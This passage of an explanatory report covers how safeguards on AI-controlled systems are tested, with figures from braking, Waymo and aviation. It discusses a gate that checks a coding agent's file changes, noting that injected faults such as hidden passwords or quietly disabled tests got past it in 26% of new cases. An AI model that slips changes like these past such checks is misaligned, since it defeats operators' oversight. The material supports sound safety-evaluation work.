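To measure how many dangerous settings each layer of Google's cooling system would catch, testers would have to feed dangerous settings to each layer and count the ones it catches. They would first have to decide which settings are dangerous, how often a layer may fail, and under what conditions.

Engineers write these decisions down as a claim that a test could disprove. For the car in the earlier examples, the claim could be "On dry roads at up to 20 m/s, version 4 of the filter lets the car hit a stationary obstacle in fewer than one in 10,000 approaches." "The filter keeps the car safe" would be too vague to test. The more specific wording also lets readers see that the claim doesn't cover wet roads or moving obstacles.

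Engineers have to measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the same version of the safeguard with the same settings, because a filter that blocks everything has no misses but many false alarms. They should measure delay from when the danger begins until the system is back under control, and the slowest cases matter more than the average. To measure lost performance, they run the AI controller in ordinary conditions with and without the safeguard. They also need to record any harm that follows an intervention. A test that ended when the Cruise car detected its collision would have recorded a success, even though the car then dragged the pedestrian.

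The number of dangerous actions that get past a safeguard depends on both its miss rate and how often the AI controller attempts such actions, so the miss rate alone does not give the accident rate.

### Causing faults on purpose

Dangerous events are usually too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They might freeze a sensor reading, delay a command, cut a network link, or replace the AI controller with a program that issues the worst commands it can. They also run similar cases without a fault to count false alarms.

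Each safeguard needs its own test, because a working safeguard can hide a broken one. If a filter blocks every injected command, the system passes the test even if its monitor is switched off. After testing each safeguard separately, engineers test the whole system, concentrating on faults in parts that several safeguards share, such as a sensor, a clock or a power supply.

A safeguard's test results depend heavily on who chooses the faults. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested a gate that checks file changes proposed by a coding agent. The first test set had 87 faults, such as a password hidden in a file or a test quietly disabled, and 87 safe changes. The gate let seven faults through. After Zabolotnii improved its detectors, it let none through and blocked two safe changes.

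Zabolotnii then had another company's AI model write new cases. The model was given the policy and a public description of the gate, but not the gate itself or the earlier cases. This time the gate let through 35 of 79 faults. Two of these came from an error in the test setup, 11 were dummy passwords that the gate ignores by design, and six were outside its scope. Correcting for these left 16 misses among 62 faults, or 26%, compared with none on the cases used to improve the gate.

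An operator may also care about some of the excluded cases. The six outside the gate's job weakened the checks inside a test. Catching them would require another safeguard, which the experiment did not include.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers every case in the model, including cases that nobody would think to test, but nothing that the model leaves out.

Simulation lets engineers repeat the same dangerous situation thousands of times, with and without the safeguard. It is useful for finding failures and comparing designs, but less reliable for estimating how often failures will occur in use, because the simulation's designer chooses how often each situation appears and how the simulated system behaves.

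A staged trial tests the real machine in situations the experimenters choose. For AAA's *Full Report* (2025), testers drove cars with pedestrian detection around a closed course at 25 miles an hour. An adult-sized target crossed in front of them at a right angle, by day and by night, in ordinary or high-visibility clothing. The trial can show whether a car brakes for that target, but not whether it would brake for a child who runs out at an angle from between parked cars.

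Field statistics cover the situations people meet, in their real proportions, but they take a long time to collect and require a fair comparison group. An accident report requires only one event and can reveal an interaction between safeguards that no test included, as the report on the Uber crash did. It cannot give a failure rate, because it doesn't count the occasions when the safeguard worked.

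These kinds of evidence are most useful when engineers use one to correct another. After an accident, engineers can add the fault that caused it to their fault-injection tests, and a failed test can show that a proof rests on a wrong assumption. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend using formal constraints to guide tests and using failed tests to refine the formal models.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

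A safeguard that never fails in testing may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a safeguard fails with a small probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

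The earlier bound of about 1 in 550 for Auto GCAS comes from applying this rule to 1,670 test recoveries, which gives 3/1,670, or 0.18%. But those recoveries took place on only 103 flights, and recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, its sensors and the weather. If each flight counted as one independent trial, the bound would be 3/103, or 2.9%. The right figure is probably between the two. Software tests have the same problem. Zabolotnii's study originally reported 280 cases, but a review found that most were near copies of each other, and the rebuilt set had 174.

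The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure. Running continuously, one machine would take 342 years and 1,000 machines would take 125 days. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The 1,000 machines would need 342 years to show that by testing alone.

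Engineers can try to reach such low rates by combining safeguards. About 3,000 trials without a failure would show that a safeguard misses fewer than one case in 1,000, and two such safeguards would together miss fewer than one in a million if their failures were independent. However, testing each safeguard separately cannot show that their failures are independent.

Software updates weaken these claims because the earlier hours were logged on the old version. If the operator of 1,000 machines updates them every 30 days, each version runs for a total of 720,000 hours. If there are no failures, those hours support a claim of less than one failure in 240,000 hours, however many years the fleet has been running. Engineers can carry over some of the earlier evidence if they can show that an update did not affect the part in question.

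*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that engineers do not have to verify a separate safeguard again when they change the main controller. This holds if they have a proof that covers every possible command. If they relied on a measured miss rate, they must measure it again, because the new controller may create dangerous situations that the old one never did.

Unrepresentative tests cause a similar problem. Suppose a fleet runs for three million hours without a failure, but only 1% of those hours are at night. This record supports a failure rate below one per million hours overall, but only below one per 10,000 hours at night. If the operator later starts a night service, the overall figure no longer applies.

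### Emergency braking, where a comparison is possible

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is close. A human drives the car, so the evidence concerns automatic intervention in general, not the supervision of an AI. But the evidence is unusually good because millions of similar cars were sold with and without the system.

The latest large estimate comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. PARTS combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

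The records did not include how far each car had travelled, so the analysts compared two kinds of crash. Emergency braking should reduce how often a car hits the one in front, but not how often another car hits it from behind. For example, if cars without the system hit the car in front 200 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with the system do so only 100 times, then cars with the system have half as many of the crashes it should prevent. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the car's model year.

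| Crashes in which the car hit the one in front | Reduction with emergency braking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

Unnecessary braking could cause a car to be hit from behind, and those crashes would enter the comparison group and make the system look better than it is. The bias is probably small, since NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that a study using actual mileage found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the crash-based method.

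Even this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the braking. Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the estimate covers both. PARTS also knew only whether a car had the system, not whether the driver had left it on. This makes the estimate less useful to an engineer studying how well the brakes work, but a regulator can still use it to judge what happens when carmakers fit them.

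A safeguard's success against one hazard is weak evidence that it will work against another. PARTS found that pedestrian emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5%. Lane-departure warnings alone did not significantly reduce crashes in which cars left the road, but warnings combined with automatic steering assistance reduced them by 5.3%.

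A follow-up, MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, looked for conditions in which emergency braking may work less well. Cars with the system made up an unusually large share of front-to-rear crashes involving older drivers, curves or slippery roads. The study did not estimate how well the braking works in those conditions, but they are good candidates for further tests.

### Waymo, where only the whole system can be measured

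By June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 840 fewer injury crashes over the distance travelled.

Waymo calculated the human rate from police reports, weighted it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised it to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. The human drivers include people who were drunk or tired, so the result does not show how Waymo's cars compare with careful drivers.

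The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently checked an earlier part of the record, about 50 million miles up to 2024, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicate reports and crashes too minor for most people to report to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

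This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these places. It cannot show how much the safeguards contribute, because there is no comparison group of Waymo cars without them. The 82% figure could come from a planner that almost never made a dangerous choice and safeguards that did nothing, or from a planner that made many and safeguards that caught nearly all of them. An engineer who wants to replace the planner or remove a safeguard needs to know which.

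Running cars on public roads without safeguards would show whether the safeguards work, but it would endanger people. Waymo could instead replay recorded interventions in a simulator with one safeguard switched off. The result would depend on how accurately the simulator predicts what other road users would have done.

Injury statistics also omit harm that is not a crash. They do not include the ambulance that Waymo's cars delayed during the San Francisco blackout or the school bus that a Waymo car passed in Austin. Waymo relies on a safety case, not these figures, to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release.

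### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) gives essentially this definition.

The main claim for the car's filter might be that the car hits fewer than one obstacle in 10,000 approaches. That would rest on smaller claims: the brakes deliver 6 m/s² on dry roads, the sensor finds the obstacle in time, the program calculates the limit correctly, and the car detects when the road is no longer dry. Brake tests would support the braking claim, and a proof would support the calculation claim. A reviewer can then look for claims with weak evidence and, more importantly, for missing claims. For example, if nobody has listed the delay before the brakes act, the car may be unsafe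 even if there is good evidence for every other claim.

UL 4600, the standard that calls for a safety case, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucks and is the latest edition listed in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

Aviation has an active standard for the Simplex arrangement, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets requirements for the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that manages their inputs. The designer turns these into requirements for a particular aircraft and tests the aircraft against them. The standard includes a worked example on ground-collision avoidance and another example on an autopilot based on machine learning. It is also meant to let designers upgrade the complex function after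 certification with few changes to the approval.

The general standards for safety-related electronics are less settled. IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft divides AI into classes and covers the first, which is roughly AI that engineers can develop and check with existing safety methods. For the second class, the draft adds requirements from a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which also appears to be unfinished. The third part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

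For now, engineers have ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that gives guidance on AI inside safety functions and on conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) links AI development to ISO 26262, the existing safety standard for vehicle electronics.

None of these documents appears to be written specifically for language-model agents. According to BSI, TS 22440 is meant to apply to all types of AI and gives specific details on machine learning, so it would not exclude such agents. Under ASTM's practice, a language model could serve as an aircraft's complex function if the designer can build a reliable monitor and recovery function around it. That condition is hard to meet for an agent that sends emails or deletes cloud storage, because those actions often can't be undone.

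### Runtime assurance contracts

Reviewers normally assess a safety case before release, but the evidence for a particular action can become outdated within minutes. Zabolotnii proposes a runtime assurance contract, a set of rules that makes an agent's authority depend on the evidence available at the time of the action. Before each important action, the system checks several conditions, such as whether the information is current, whether the component is suitable for the task, and whether any required reviewer can answer in time. If any condition fails or is unknown, the agent is not allowed to act, however good the other results are.

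Suppose an agent prepares a medication order from an old list of the patient's drugs. The contract requires the agent to refresh the list and then send the order to a qualified clinician. If no clinician can respond in time, the order waits or stops. If the order changes after the clinician approves it, the approval lapses.

An alternative to the contract is to add up risk scores and block an action when the total reaches a threshold. With alarms weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, no single alarm can block an action. In Zabolotnii's first set of cases, this rule let through 56 of the 63 faults it should have blocked. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, the smallest weight, made its decisions identical to the contract's. A designer can get the same protection from a score if any one alarm is enough to block the action. Neither method blocks a fault that no detector picks up.

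Keeping track of changes can improve on a simple check of current conditions. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short scenarios involving outdated approvals, changed rules and unavailable reviewers. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18, compared with 12 for the simple check. But in a later test with 72 simulated requests to merge code, a conventional program with the same policy made the same decisions as the contract. The proposal is a useful way to write down what an agent must show before it acts, but there is no evidence yet that it makes deployed systems safer.

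### The strongest evidence for each pattern

Al-Refai and colleagues call for aviation-style graded certification across all four fields, but the evidence is still too uneven for one scale. Each cell below gives the strongest kind of evidence found for a pattern and its main gap.

| Pattern | Power grids | Vehicles and aircraft | Computing | Communication networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Tests on standard grid models; no live grid | Design example; no measurements | Benchmarks with planted attacks (Progent); little evidence from real use | Emulated campus network (LUMI); no record from service |
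| Check or filter before a command takes effect | Simulated repairs (Grid-Agent); the model may not match the real grid | Proof and F-16 flight tests; a human gave the commands | Error rates on real coding actions (Claude Code); only 52 overreaching actions | Tests on real policies; only nine conflicts to find |
| Monitor | No measured case found; nearest is simulated traffic lights | Tests on images of new runways; too many good images rejected | Injected faults (*SOL*); one server, with faults chosen to suit the checks | Video-streaming tests; no test of network control |
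| Fallback controller | Simulated microgrid; far simpler than a national grid | Field records of emergency braking and Auto GCAS; human drivers and pilots | Google's cooling system in service; no failure rate for the switch | Video-streaming tests; a failed switch there endangers nobody |
| Human approval or supervision | Descriptions of advisory use; no measured catch rate | Accident report and company filing (Waymo); no error rate for remote staff | Experiment with 1,053 testers; they were not protecting their own projects | Trial with 26 users (LUMI); they checked the wording, not the effects |
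| Containment and rollback | Rollback in simulation (Grid-Agent); cannot undo a real blackout | None found for rollback; nobody can undo a collision | Comparison with and without undo (STRATUS); only 13 problems | Outage report (Meta); no AI controller involved |
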